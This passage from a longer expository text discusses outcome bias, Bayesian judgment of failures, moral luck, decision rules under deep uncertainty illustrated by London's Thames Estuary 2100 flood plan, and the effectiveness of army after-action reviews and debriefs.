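A person can judge the odds correctly and still show *outcome bias*, which means rating a decision as better or worse because of its result when the information behind it was the same. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by stating the odds in advance.

In their best-known case, a 55-year-old man has given up work he enjoys because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Counting only years of life, this is a good gamble, because surgery gives him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average, instead of 10. Relief from pain makes it better, although a cautious man could reasonably refuse.

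Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated this decision and 14 other medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Baron and Hershey told them to rate the thinking behind each decision. Each student saw both versions of the bypass case, with other cases in between. The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, students gave the successful version a higher rating 44 per cent of the time and a lower one 9 per cent of the time. They rated both versions the same in the rest, partly because many students remembered their earlier answers and repeated them.

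The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they did not, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with bets decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300, which has an expected value of $240. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he turned it down. They rated his decision to take the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

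In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people after registering their plans. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare the two outcomes or repeat an earlier answer.

| Who decided to operate | Average rating if the patient lived | Average rating if the patient died |
|---|---|---|
| the physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
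| the patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

This is strong evidence that the outcome affected the ratings in the bypass case, though we can infer little from it about decisions outside medicine. The average ratings stayed above zero even after a death, so people on the whole still thought the decision was correct. Aiyer and colleagues did not include a group that read no outcome, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

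Baron and Hershey had asked eight of their students whether outcomes should affect such ratings, and seven said no. In the online study, only 44 people said that the outcome should not count. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), which broke their own rule. Most of the others were following their rule that the outcome should count. An economist may think that rule is mistaken, but accepting a mistaken rule is a different error from failing to apply a rule one accepts.

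Outcome bias might just be a result of hindsight bias, because operating looks reckless to someone who thinks the death was foreseeable. Stating the 8 per cent risk was meant to prevent this. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch tested the two explanations in an internet study of how people looked back on the 2012 London Olympics. People's judgments depended independently on how successful they thought the Games had been and how foreseeable they thought that outcome was. This suggests that correcting one bias would not remove the other.

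Outcome bias matters for the next step because people use past decisions to choose whom to trust. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. The ordinary deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the "mystery deck" had unknown proportions. In one version, the classmate tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one.

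If every mix of colours is equally likely at the start, drawing a red card from the mystery deck raises the chance of another to about two thirds, so a classmate who has just won should stay with that deck. A black card lowers the chance of red to about one third, so a classmate who has just lost should switch. Both switched, so the one who lost made the better second decision. But the students tended to reward the winner instead. After seeing a winner, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. After seeing a loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

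People make the same mistake when judging their own decisions. Lewis and Simmons (2020) cite studies showing that this bias can affect later decisions, including how people invest in laboratory experiments, whether they evacuate for hurricanes and which players basketball coaches select. Aiyer and colleagues describe the basketball study, which found that coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when the loss was too narrow to be informative.

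### What a failure shows

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can help people judge a decision when they don't know everything the decider knew, as is often the case in ordinary life. A bad result may then be a clue that the decider missed something or ignored a warning, so it is reasonable to hold an inquiry after a space shuttle explodes. In the bypass case, the judge knows everything relevant that the physician knew, so the judge learns nothing more about the physician's reasoning from the death.

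The strength of the clue depends on how often good and bad decision-making would each have led to the same result. Suppose a hospital committee chooses which patients should have a risky operation. You know little about how the committee works, but you think there is a 70 per cent chance that its procedure is sound. Of the patients chosen, 10 per cent die under a sound procedure and 40 per cent under an unsound one. Now suppose that one of the chosen patients dies.

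Imagine 100 committees like this one. Seventy are sound, and 7 of them would have a death in a single case. Thirty are unsound, and 12 of them would have a death. That makes 19 committees with a death, of which 7 are sound, so a death lowers the chance that yours is sound from 70 per cent to 7/19, or about 37 per cent. This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

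The same calculation is easier to repeat with odds. The committee starts with odds of 7 to 3 in favour of the procedure being sound. Since a death is four times as likely with an unsound procedure, each death divides the odds by four. A survival is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely with a sound procedure, so each survival multiplies the odds by 1.5.

| Results so far | Chance that the procedure is sound |
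|---|---|
| none | 70% |
| 1 death | 37% |
| 2 deaths | 13% |
| 3 deaths | 4% |
| 1 death and 4 survivals | 75% |
| 3 deaths and 17 survivals | 97% |

One death should worry you, because the committee is now more likely to be unsound than sound. But the death does not show that operating on that patient was wrong, since one patient in ten dies even when the committee chooses well. Three deaths in a row make it very hard to keep trusting the procedure.

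In the table's last row, the same three deaths occur among 20 operations, and the committee looks better than it did at the start. Readers of a newspaper that reports only the deaths would arrive at 4 per cent, when the full record supports 97 per cent. Anyone judging a procedure therefore has to count its successes too, including those nobody thought worth investigating.

The deaths must also be independent, meaning that once you know whether the procedure is sound, one death does not make another more likely. If a single contaminated drug killed all three patients, their deaths provide little more evidence about the committee than one death would. The right figure would then be close to 37 per cent, not 4.

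A reviewer should set the failure rates before looking at the result. After a death, the reviewer may feel that no sound committee could have chosen this patient, and so lower a sound committee's failure rate from 10 per cent to 2. The death then reduces the chance that the committee is sound to about 10 per cent instead of 37. The reviewer has used the death twice, once to change the failure rate and again as evidence about the committee. In this way, hindsight bias can enter a calculation that looks careful.

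### Decisions that happen only once

A hospital can check its failure rates against thousands of earlier operations, but a government deciding whether to go to war has no comparable record. The fact that no nuclear war happened in the 1960s rules out only an estimate of 100 per cent. As Fischhoff points out, nobody can refute a person who says the chance was 7 per cent, or 98.6 per cent.

Under deep uncertainty, people may not agree on any of the numbers in the committee example. Suppose they agree that unsound procedures fail 40 per cent of the time but not on how hard the problem is, so that a sound procedure might fail between 10 and 35 per cent of the time. After one failure, the chance that the procedure was sound is then between 37 and 67 per cent. People may also start with different estimates of that chance. With the original failure rates, someone who began at 90 per cent should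 drop to 69 after one failure, and someone who began at 50 should drop to 20. So even people who agree about what happened may disagree about whether to trust the same people again.

People with different values may also disagree about whether a project failed. If the people in charge choose the test of success after seeing the result, almost any project can pass.

A written record made at the time solves some of these problems. Memory is a poor substitute because, as the Nixon study shows, people sincerely recall making better forecasts than they did. A useful record includes the options considered, how likely the deciders thought the main outcomes were, and what would count as failure. Later judges can then see whether the deciders gave a disaster a 10 per cent chance or never thought of it. A disaster rated at 10 per cent may need no change of method, but one they never considered suggests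 that they should look for a wider range of possible outcomes next time.

Keeping a record of forecasts also helps people learn from a large decision they make only once. A country may build only one high-speed railway, but its planners make hundreds of forecasts about tunnelling speeds, land prices and delivery dates. If about a tenth of the events they called 10 per cent likely happened, their estimates deserve some trust, but if half did, their estimate for the next stage probably needs changing too. These forecasts are rarely independent, since one period of inflation can spoil dozens of them, so a hundred errors may be much weaker evidence than they seem.

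Keeping records would not make every judgment fair. Officials who expect blame may write vaguely, or list every imaginable risk so they can later claim to have foreseen whatever happens. Baron and Hershey note that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive those who judge them. A judge may then have to rely on results because the records are worthless.

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help. Researchers have long supposed that the bias makes people overconfident in their next decisions, which would be an important practical harm. But Silverstein (2025) writes in his dissertation, *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, that to his knowledge nobody had yet produced evidence of this effect.

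### Gauguin leaves his family

So far, outcomes have mattered only as evidence. Williams proposed a different role for them in *Moral Luck*, a paper he gave in 1976 and later revised. He imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family in need so that he can paint in Tahiti. This Gauguin cares about the people he is hurting. He goes anyway because he hopes to become a great painter, and he can't know whether he will.

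Williams holds that if anything can justify Gauguin's choice, it is success. His argument can be put like this:

1. When Gauguin leaves, neither he nor anyone else can know whether he has the gift for great painting.
2. No rule he could apply at the time would settle whether he may go. A rule permitting great artists to leave is useless to someone who doesn't know whether he is one, and a rule permitting anyone who is convinced of his own greatness would excuse the self-deceived.
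3. If he becomes a great painter, he will have a ground for thinking that he was right to go. If he turns out to lack the gift, he will have none.

So whether he was justified depends on how things turn out, which is partly a matter of luck.

For Williams, only a failure that comes from the project itself, in this case from Gauguin's lack of talent, leaves Gauguin unjustified. If he reaches Tahiti and paints badly for years, his failure shows that he was wrong about himself. If he injures his hands on the voyage and can never paint again, his sacrifice has been for nothing, but the injury does not show that he was wrong about himself. Williams also accepts that success may not justify Gauguin to his family, who can go on blaming him even if the paintings are masterpieces.

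### Nagel's four kinds of luck

Thomas Nagel's reply to Williams, also called *Moral Luck*, presents the trouble as a conflict within ordinary moral thinking. Most people accept that we should not blame anyone for what is outside their control. But when they blame people in practice, they take account of many things that nobody controls. Nagel finds luck in four places:

- In results. A driver who has not had his brakes checked kills a child who runs into the road. If no child had been there, he would have had much less to blame himself for.
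- In circumstances. Someone who became an officer in a Nazi concentration camp might have lived harmlessly if the Nazis had never come to power. Someone else lived harmlessly in Argentina only because business had taken him there from Germany in 1930.
- In character. People do not choose the temperaments they start with, but others blame them for being cold or envious.
- In causes. Earlier events that a person did not control shape even the decision to act.

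*Moral luck* is the apparent dependence of blame or justification on things outside a person's control. Nagel thinks that we cannot remove it just by judging intentions instead of results, because luck affects intentions too. If we subtracted everything due to luck, almost nothing would be left for anyone to be responsible for. He does not think the problem has a satisfactory solution.

Only luck in results bears directly on judging a decision by how it turned out, because a person can be lucky in character or circumstances whatever happens later. Someone can reject luck in results and still be puzzled by the other three kinds. Nagel also doubted that Gauguin's case was about morality at all. If success cannot justify Gauguin to the people he left but does determine how he feels about his life, his deepest feelings about it may not be moral ones.

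### Does success justify him, or only tell us something?

Many philosophers reply that luck in results changes what people learn or feel but not whether the choice was justified. Norvin Richards, for example, argues in *Luck and Desert* (1986) that luck affects how clearly other people can see what someone deserves. On this view, a masterpiece is evidence that Gauguin had talent all along. He may have had reasons for confidence that his neighbours could not see, such as his own sense of how fast his work was improving, so it is fair to think better of his judgment afterwards. The calculation about the committee works the same way.

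The reply is strongest when two people have the same evidence. Suppose two painters have equally promising sketches, equally encouraging teachers and families in equal need, and both leave them to paint. One turns out to be great and the other mediocre. A friend advising them both the night before they sailed would have had no reason to tell one to go and the other to stay. If it was wrong to leave a family on such slight evidence, it is hard to see how the great painter could have been right to do so.

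Williams could answer that he is asking what a person can truthfully think about their choice when they look back, not giving advice. But a successful Gauguin would probably remember having been more certain of his gift than he was, much as Fischhoff and Beyth's participants misremembered their predictions about Nixon's trips. Feeling justified in retrospect is therefore poor evidence of having been justified. This does not refute Williams, since a biased person can still be right, but it weakens any argument that starts from how naturally a successful artist would feel vindicated.

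The reply is weaker against Williams's second premise. To say that Gauguin's choice was justified or unjustified when he made it, we need a standard that he could have met then. To calculate expected value, he would have needed a probability that he would become a great painter and a way to compare great paintings with his children's hardship, and he had neither. If he stayed, he might come to value family life more than art, and if he left, he might come to care about little except painting, so he had no neutral set of values for comparing the two lives.

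Even so, some standards are available. Gauguin could have tested his talent by painting for a few years near home, arranged money for his children, or set a date to return if the work was going badly. These steps would have made his decision better, whatever he later painted. But reasonable people could agree on all this and still not know whether he should have gone. In that case, the choice may have been neither clearly justified nor clearly unjustified. He can be glad he succeeded, but success does not become the standard for judging his choice just because no standard settled the question beforehand.

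### Two careless drivers

Two drivers neglect their brakes equally and drive home along the same street at the same speed. One hits and kills a child who runs into the road, and the other gets home safely. Most people would blame the first driver far more. Baron and Hershey cite an experiment by Walster (1966) in which people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. Aiyer and colleagues describe a similar result from Tostain and Lebreuilly (2008).

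In real cases this reaction is partly sensible, because a death is evidence of carelessness. Suppose one driver in ten is careless and careless drivers are ten times as likely to kill someone. A death then raises the chance that the driver was careless from 10 per cent to about 53. But we already know that the two drivers in the example were equally careless, so the death cannot be evidence of a difference between them. If blame depends on how carelessly someone drove, they deserve equal blame. Michael Zimmerman writes in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002) that the driver who killed the child is responsible for more things, but not to a greater degree.

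The law need not treat the two drivers alike. Baron and Hershey give two practical reasons for punishing worse results more severely. First, courts usually can't find out exactly what a driver knew, and the severity of the harm is a clue to negligence. Second, even when they can find out, a simple rule based on results may set a clearer precedent for others. Both reasons concern the effects of having a rule, so a judge can accept them and still think the luckier driver is just as much at fault.

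Even if the two drivers are equally to blame, a difference between them remains. The driver who killed the child has reason to face the parents, tell them what happened and help them if they will let her. It would be strange if she felt only what a bystander feels. Williams called this special feeling about harm one has caused *agent-regret*, and it can be fitting even for a driver who did nothing wrong. The other driver can be horrified at what he might have done, but he harmed no one, so he has nobody to apologise to and does not owe any parents what she owes the parents of the child she killed.

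These differences concern what the two drivers should do now. The death left one of them with duties that the other does not have, even though their earlier decisions were equally bad. Both have the same reason to get their brakes repaired before they drive again. The driver who got home safely is probably less likely to do it, because nothing happened to make him think he had decided badly.

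## London's flood defences: choosing next steps when the odds are unknown

Officials who plan a city's flood defences have to act before anyone knows how high the water will rise, and what they build will stand for decades. In 2012 the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London. The plan commits the agency to the next few steps, keeps several later ones open, and includes regular checks on the forecasts it relies on.

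### A barrier with an end date

The main danger comes from storm tides. When a North Sea storm coincides with a high tide, low air pressure and strong winds can push a surge up the estuary. After a flood of this kind in 1953, the government built the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich in east London. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, it works with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments. Upstream of the barrier, the walls hold back ordinary high tides, and the agency closes the gates when it forecasts a tide that would come over the walls. The barrier does not protect areas downstream, so the walls there have to be high enough for storm tides too.

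These defences protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Environment Agency's ten-year monitoring review. The barrier's designers expected it to last until 2030, but the agency now expects to use it until 2070. Replacing it would be slow. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a 2008 conference paper, reports that engineers took 30 years to plan and build the barrier and its related defences.

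Nobody knows how high the sea will be by then. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, it rose by about 15 cm between 1911 and 2018, an average of 1.4 mm a year. From 1990 to 2018 the average was 3.6 mm a year. The agency plans for a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, the highest scenario in the official British projections of 2018. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) describes a newer study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol, which projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100. In the study's "reasonable worst-case scenario", ice sheets become unstable and the sea rises more than 15 metres by 2300.

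How far the sea rises depends on how much carbon countries emit and how the Antarctic ice behaves, and scientists don't agree on the probabilities for either. An expected-value calculation would hide this deep uncertainty. The agency could spend billions on a barrier that London does not need for a century, or wait until it has too little time to build one.

### A table of regrets

Suppose a city can build a barrier now, do nothing, or reinforce its walls now and build a barrier later only if the sea rises a lot. The table gives the total cost of each option, including flood damage, in invented units. An option's regret is how much more it costs than the cheapest option in the same future.

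| Option | Cost if the rise is small | Cost if the rise is large | Regret if small | Regret if large | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reinforce and wait | 4 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A city that wants to minimise its worst possible cost should build now, because it will then pay 10 whatever happens. Under minimax regret, which the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), it should reinforce and wait, because waiting could leave it at most 4 worse off than the best choice would have, compared with 10 for building now.

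The two rules also treat unavoidable costs differently. Suppose that, in the future with a small rise, droughts would cost the city 20 whatever it did about the sea. The costs in that column become 30 for building, 24 for waiting and 20 for doing nothing. The worst costs of the three options are now 30, 24 and 30, so a city minimising its worst cost should switch to waiting, although the droughts have nothing to do with its walls. The regrets stay the same because the 20 is added to every option, so in this respect minimax regret agrees with the bygones rule.

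But it has a fault too. Suppose an insurer offers to provide a barrier for 50 if the rise is small and 2 if it is large. The cheapest response to a large rise now costs 2 instead of 10, so the regrets in that column change.

| Option | Regret if the rise is small | Regret if the rise is large | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Reinforce and wait | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 28 | 28 |
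| Accept the offer | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Under minimax regret, the city should turn the offer down, since the offer's largest regret is 50. Yet the rejected offer still changes the city's choice between the other options, because the city should now build at once instead of waiting.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this in *Rational Selection of Decision Functions* (1954). The rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this principle, adding an option that you do not choose should not change which of the others you choose. The insurer's offer changes neither the sea nor the building costs, yet if the insurer withdraws it, the city should go back to waiting under the rule. A consultant who wanted a barrier could get one by adding a suitable losing option to the list, and even honest planners can never be sure that their list is complete.

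Defenders answer that regret depends by definition on what was possible, so a new option matters even to someone who rejects it. After a large rise, an inquiry could ask why the city paid 13 when it could have paid 2. This is a good answer for officials who expect to face one, but it is less persuasive for residents, who pay the same bills whether or not the insurer made an offer. The inquiry would also judge the city by the outcome, since nobody knew beforehand that the rise would be large.

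A better defence is that the other rules have faults too. In *Games Against Nature* (1954), the mathematician John Milnor compared several rules for choosing without probabilities and showed that none satisfied every condition on a short list of plausible ones. Minimising the worst cost gives the same answer with or without the insurer, but it fails the drought test. A planner can limit the harm from minimax regret's faults by agreeing on a list of workable options before calculating anything, and by showing how the answer changes when one is removed.

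### Testing a plan against many futures

Two futures are enough for a textbook, but a real estuary has many more. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed a method at RAND that became known as robust decision making. It works roughly as follows:

1. Planners list the possible plans, the results they care about and the things they are unsure of, and build a computer model that connects them.
2. They run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without deciding how likely each combination is.
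3. They search the results for the conditions that make a promising plan fail. A set of walls might fail, for instance, only when the sea rises fast and the ground sinks as well.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, often by adding a step to take only if the conditions start to appear, and run the model again.
5. They show officials the weaknesses that remain and ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be to justify a different plan.

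The first table illustrates the last step. Let *p* be the chance of a large rise. The average cost is 10 for building now, 4 + 9*p* for reinforcing and waiting, and 30*p* for doing nothing. Reinforcing and waiting is cheaper than doing nothing if *p* is above 4/21 (about 19 per cent) and cheaper than building now if *p* is below two thirds. An official who puts the chance at 30 per cent and one who puts it at 60 per cent can therefore agree to reinforce and wait. The insurer's offer, which costs 50 − 48*p* on average, does not change this range.

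With this method, planners can replace a dispute about one number with a narrower question, as the planners of Boston's reservoirs did. But the method cannot protect against a mistake in the model itself, such as leaving out the collapse of an ice sheet, because all the thousands of runs would repeat the mistake.

### What waiting is worth

Reinforcing does well in the table because the city can decide about the barrier later, when it knows more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the value of waiting to decide in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers the development of natural land that nobody can later restore. They showed that if people may learn more about the land's value, they have a reason to delay developing it, even if they do not mind risk.

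To put a number on this in the city's case, suppose the chance of a large rise is one half. Suppose also that reinforced walls without a barrier would bring the total cost of a large rise to 30. If the city had to fix its whole plan today, it would have four choices:

- build now, for 10;
- do nothing, for 15 on average;
- reinforce now and build a barrier later whatever happens, for 13;
- reinforce now and never build a barrier, for 17 on average.

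The best of these costs 10. The city pays 8.5 on average if it reinforces first and builds only if the sea makes it necessary. Keeping the choice open saves the city 1.5, which is the option value.

The calculation assumes that the city will notice a large rise in time. Let *m* be the share of large rises where the city notices too late or argues for too long, and so pays 30. The average cost of waiting is then 8.5 + 8.5*m*, so building now is better if *m* is above about 18 per cent.

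Option value can also be a reason to spend money early. If a city does nothing while developers build over the only good site for a barrier, that choice is irreversible. Buying the site first may be worthwhile even if the city never uses it.

### Pathways and trigger points

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues combined these ideas in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). Planners map the possible measures and the order in which they could follow one another, instead of choosing one design for the century. They begin with a target, such as keeping the chance of a flood below one in 1,000 a year. For each measure, they work out the conditions in which it would no longer meet the target, such as a rise of 40 cm. They use several climate scenarios to estimate the earliest and latest years in which those conditions might arrive. Finally, they choose first steps that leave good routes open,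 and decide what to watch and the level, called the trigger point, at which to begin the next measure.

A trigger has to allow for the lead time, which is how long the next measure takes to plan and build. Let *H* be the rise at which the present walls stop being good enough, *L* the lead time in years, and *r* the rise per year during that time. The city has to start planning the next measure when the sea has risen by *H* − *L* × *r*.

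Suppose *H* is 40 cm and *L* is 30 years. If the sea rises by 4 mm a year, it will rise by 12 cm during the work, so the city can wait until the rise reaches 28 cm before starting. At 10 mm a year, it will rise by 30 cm during the work, so the city has to start at 10 cm. If the city waits for 28 cm and the sea then speeds up to 10 mm a year, the water will reach the limit after 12 years and the new defences will be finished 18 years too late.

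### The routes open to London

The Thames plan was an early and influential example of this approach. Its authors grouped the measures into four packages, as Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* describes. The agency now lists seven options for the barrier:

- upgrade the existing barrier;
- upgrade it later, and first create four areas of marsh that can store flood water;
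- build a new barrier with one set of gates, further downstream at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach (two options);
- build or convert a barrier with two sets of gates and with locks for ships, at Long Reach, Gravesend Reach or the existing site (three options).

The first four have very similar balances of costs and benefits. The three with locks cost more and would do more harm to the river, and the Environment Agency thinks projections do not justify them yet. But it expects London to need one of them by 2120, when the gates may have to close so often that ships could not get through without locks.

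Engineers could add locks and a second set of gates later to any of the cheaper options, whether a new barrier at either downstream site or the existing barrier after further improvements. The agency can therefore choose a simpler design now without knowing how sea levels will change over the next century.

Keeping the routes open already requires some action. Parts of a barrier stand on land, and land along the estuary is in high demand, so the agency needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one. It has marked out 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, and it plans to narrow these areas down and secure the sites by 2050.

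The routes have limits. In *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London*, Hall, Harvey and Manning examine what the city would need up to 2300. They identify two thresholds, one of which is the point where a movable barrier is no longer enough without powerful pumps.

### What the agency watches

The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including the sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the walls, the use of the barrier and the number of people and buildings at risk. The others are erosion, wildlife habitat, the value of the riverside and public attitudes to flooding. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* schedules a review every five years and an update of the whole plan every ten.

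The clearest limit is on how often the barrier closes. The agency wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year because they wear out the gates, leave less time for maintenance and delay ships. As the sea rises, more tides will threaten to come over the upstream walls, so the agency will have to close the gates more often. It can reduce closures again by raising those walls and letting higher tides through. To decide when to raise them, it estimates when closures will reach the limit, using projections of the average height of spring tides, the especially high tides that occur about twice a month.

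When the projections change, the agency changes the date of each stage of work but not the planned height of the walls. It therefore does not have to reconsider the whole design at each review. If the sea rises faster than expected, landowners and councils have to do the same work sooner.

### What the reviews changed

*Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the Environment Agency's first check of the plan after a few years, reported that the sea had risen by about 4.5 mm a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan's projection. A statistical projection from past measurements suggested that the sea was unlikely to rise much faster than the plan assumed. But in 2018 the Met Office published new climate projections, and the agency decided to base its next update on the highest of them.

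The latest full update came out in 2023. The table compares its dates with the original ones, using the 2021 review and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | Original date | Date since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of the downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| First raising of the upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choice of an option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
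| Chosen option in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of the upstream walls | 2100 | 2090 |

The upstream date moved because the agency was using a higher projection and had also raised its estimate of how high spring tides already were. In its press release, the Environment Agency cited accelerating sea-level rise and better climate models. The barrier decision moved because the agency wanted more time for planning and approval, though it still expected to need the chosen option by 2070. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15 but left the deadline at 2040, so planning has to begin between 2025 and 2030.

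The original plan favoured either upgrading the barrier at Woolwich or building a new one at Long Reach. The update put every option back under consideration because the options' costs and benefits had become more similar. The agency will compare them again by 2030.

The Environment Agency moved the dates mainly because it looked at the causes of future closures, above all the height of the sea, as well as at the closures themselves. The number of closures varies so much from year to year that, by the time of the agency's 2021 review, there was still no statistically significant increase. If the agency had waited for a clear trend in closures, it would have kept the old dates.

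### Earlier decisions as starting points and forecasts

Planners who use these methods start from what earlier decisions have left them. The barrier cost £535 million in 1982, or about £2.6 billion in today's money according to The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site. That money is a sunk cost, but the barrier itself matters a great deal because planners can now choose to upgrade it.

The reviews also check the forecasts in past decisions against what has happened. Because the agency wrote down its projections and deadlines in 2012, hindsight bias is less able to distort the comparison. Reviewers can change the 2065 deadline to 2050 without settling whether 2065 was a reasonable choice given the evidence at the time.

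This is enough for choosing the next date, but the agency's past errors also help show how far to trust its next forecast. The walls are deteriorating faster than the agency expected. According to the Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100*, the plan will cost about £16.2 billion from 2023 to 2100, around 50 per cent more than the 2012 estimate, though inflation explains part of the increase. Planning takes longer than the agency thought, and upstream defences need raising sooner. The agency was too pessimistic about tidal habitat, and has halved its estimate of how much the estuary would lose, from 1,200 hectares to 598. But its early forecasts of time and cost were too optimistic, which is a reason to leave a wider margin before the next deadline.

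### When waiting goes wrong

A report in August 2026 suggested that the margin may already be too small. The Greenwich Wire, citing the Financial Times, says senior Environment Agency officials told ministers that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion. That is more than the agency's published estimate for the whole plan to 2100, although the two figures may be in different years' prices.

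If the work takes 30 years, a barrier approved in 2040 would be ready in 2070, the published deadline. To have one between 2050 and 2060, the government would need to decide between 2020 and 2030. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke had already questioned the timetable in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, noting that London got its barrier 31 years after the 1953 flood.

The same report put closures at 50 a year by 2035, which is 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. Some of those closures may be avoidable, because the Environment Agency also shuts the gates to protect west London when heavy rain swells the river, and it plans to stop doing so by 2035. The agency has not withdrawn the 2070 date in its published plan, and it told the Financial Times that it is still assessing whether to upgrade or replace the barrier. In the same month, it added a summary of its 15-year monitoring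 review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page. The earlier replacement date therefore remains a press account of what officials told ministers, but the warning is serious enough to justify bringing the decision forward.

Better measurement would not remove this danger. For the sea at Southend to rise by 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, it would have to rise by almost 13 mm a year on average after 2018, more than three times the recent rate. Planners cannot tell from the measurements made so far whether it will. By the time they can, it may be too late to start a project with a 30-year lead time. When lead times are this long, planners have to base their triggers on forecasts, which brings back the uncertainty that pathways were supposed to help them avoid.

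Waiting costs money even when it turns out to be right. The agency has to maintain an ageing barrier, hold land for designs it will never build and pay for repeated studies. Owners of riverside land do not know what they may do with it. In parts of the outer estuary, few properties would benefit from higher defences, so the agency will keep the defences there at their present height while the sea rises, and those places will flood more often.

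Some steps also cannot be undone. A wall built too low can lead to deaths, and a district built on the site of a future barrier would be hard to remove. Arrow and Fisher's argument for delay applies to barriers because they are expensive and permanent, but a flood can also do permanent harm. Whether to wait depends on whether building too early or too late would be harder to correct, and on how soon the city could notice the mistake.

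A trigger also has no effect unless somebody acts on it. Delaying a barrier by a year adds little risk and saves a government a large bill, so each government may find it reasonable to wait another year. The self-torturer faced the same problem when he considered his device one setting at a time. Agreeing on a limit in advance can help, but the agency cannot carry out the plan alone. It maintains only 12 per cent of the more than 3,000 walls and embankments, which make up 39 per cent of the total length. In most of London it can repair a neglected wall and charge the owner. Elsewhere it has no express power to make owners do the work.

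## Reviewing a failure before going on: army debriefs and OpenAI's incidents of 2026

The Environment Agency can check its plan for London every five years because the sea rises slowly. After a failed exercise or a break-in, people usually have to review what happened much more quickly, often while others are waiting for them to start again. Psychologists have found that structured discussions of a specific event usually improve the next attempt, but that dwelling on a failure can make the next decision worse.

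### The army's four questions

The US Army developed the *after-action review* at its training centres in the 1970s. Soon after an exercise or operation, the people who took part meet to work out what happened. The army's handbook, *A Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (1993), takes them through roughly four questions:

1. What was supposed to happen?
2. What did happen?
3. What went right or wrong, and why?
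4. How should we do the task next time?

In an informal review, the unit's own leader runs the discussion on the spot. A formal review uses outside observers who watched the exercise. In both, soldiers of every rank speak, and the leader asks questions instead of giving a verdict.

Suppose a platoon had to reach a bridge by dawn and arrived two hours late. To answer the first question, the soldiers have to state the plan before they argue about the result, so nobody can quietly change the standard afterwards. In answering the second, they may learn that half of them waited at the wrong crossroads. "Poor discipline" is too vague an answer to the third because it gives them nothing to practise, but if they find that a radio battery died and nobody carried a spare, they know to pack one next time.

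### How much debriefs help

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined results from 46 samples with 2,136 people. They counted a discussion as a debrief only if it involved participants actively, aimed at improvement rather than judgment, covered specific events, and drew on more than one source of information.

On average, debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had a debrief would outperform one who did not about 68 times in 100. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as an improvement of about 25 per cent, which probably means that a debrief would move the average person from the 50th to about the 75th percentile of those without one, not that people got a quarter more done. The effect was similar for teams and individuals, and in simulated and real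 settings.

Debriefs helped more when the participants, the topic and the measure matched, for example when a whole team discussed its teamwork and the researchers then measured how the team performed. A facilitator and a clear structure also seemed to help, though the evidence was weaker.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. It found a slightly larger average effect of 0.79 standard deviations, or about 71 wins in 100. The effect varied with the design of the review and the kind of task.

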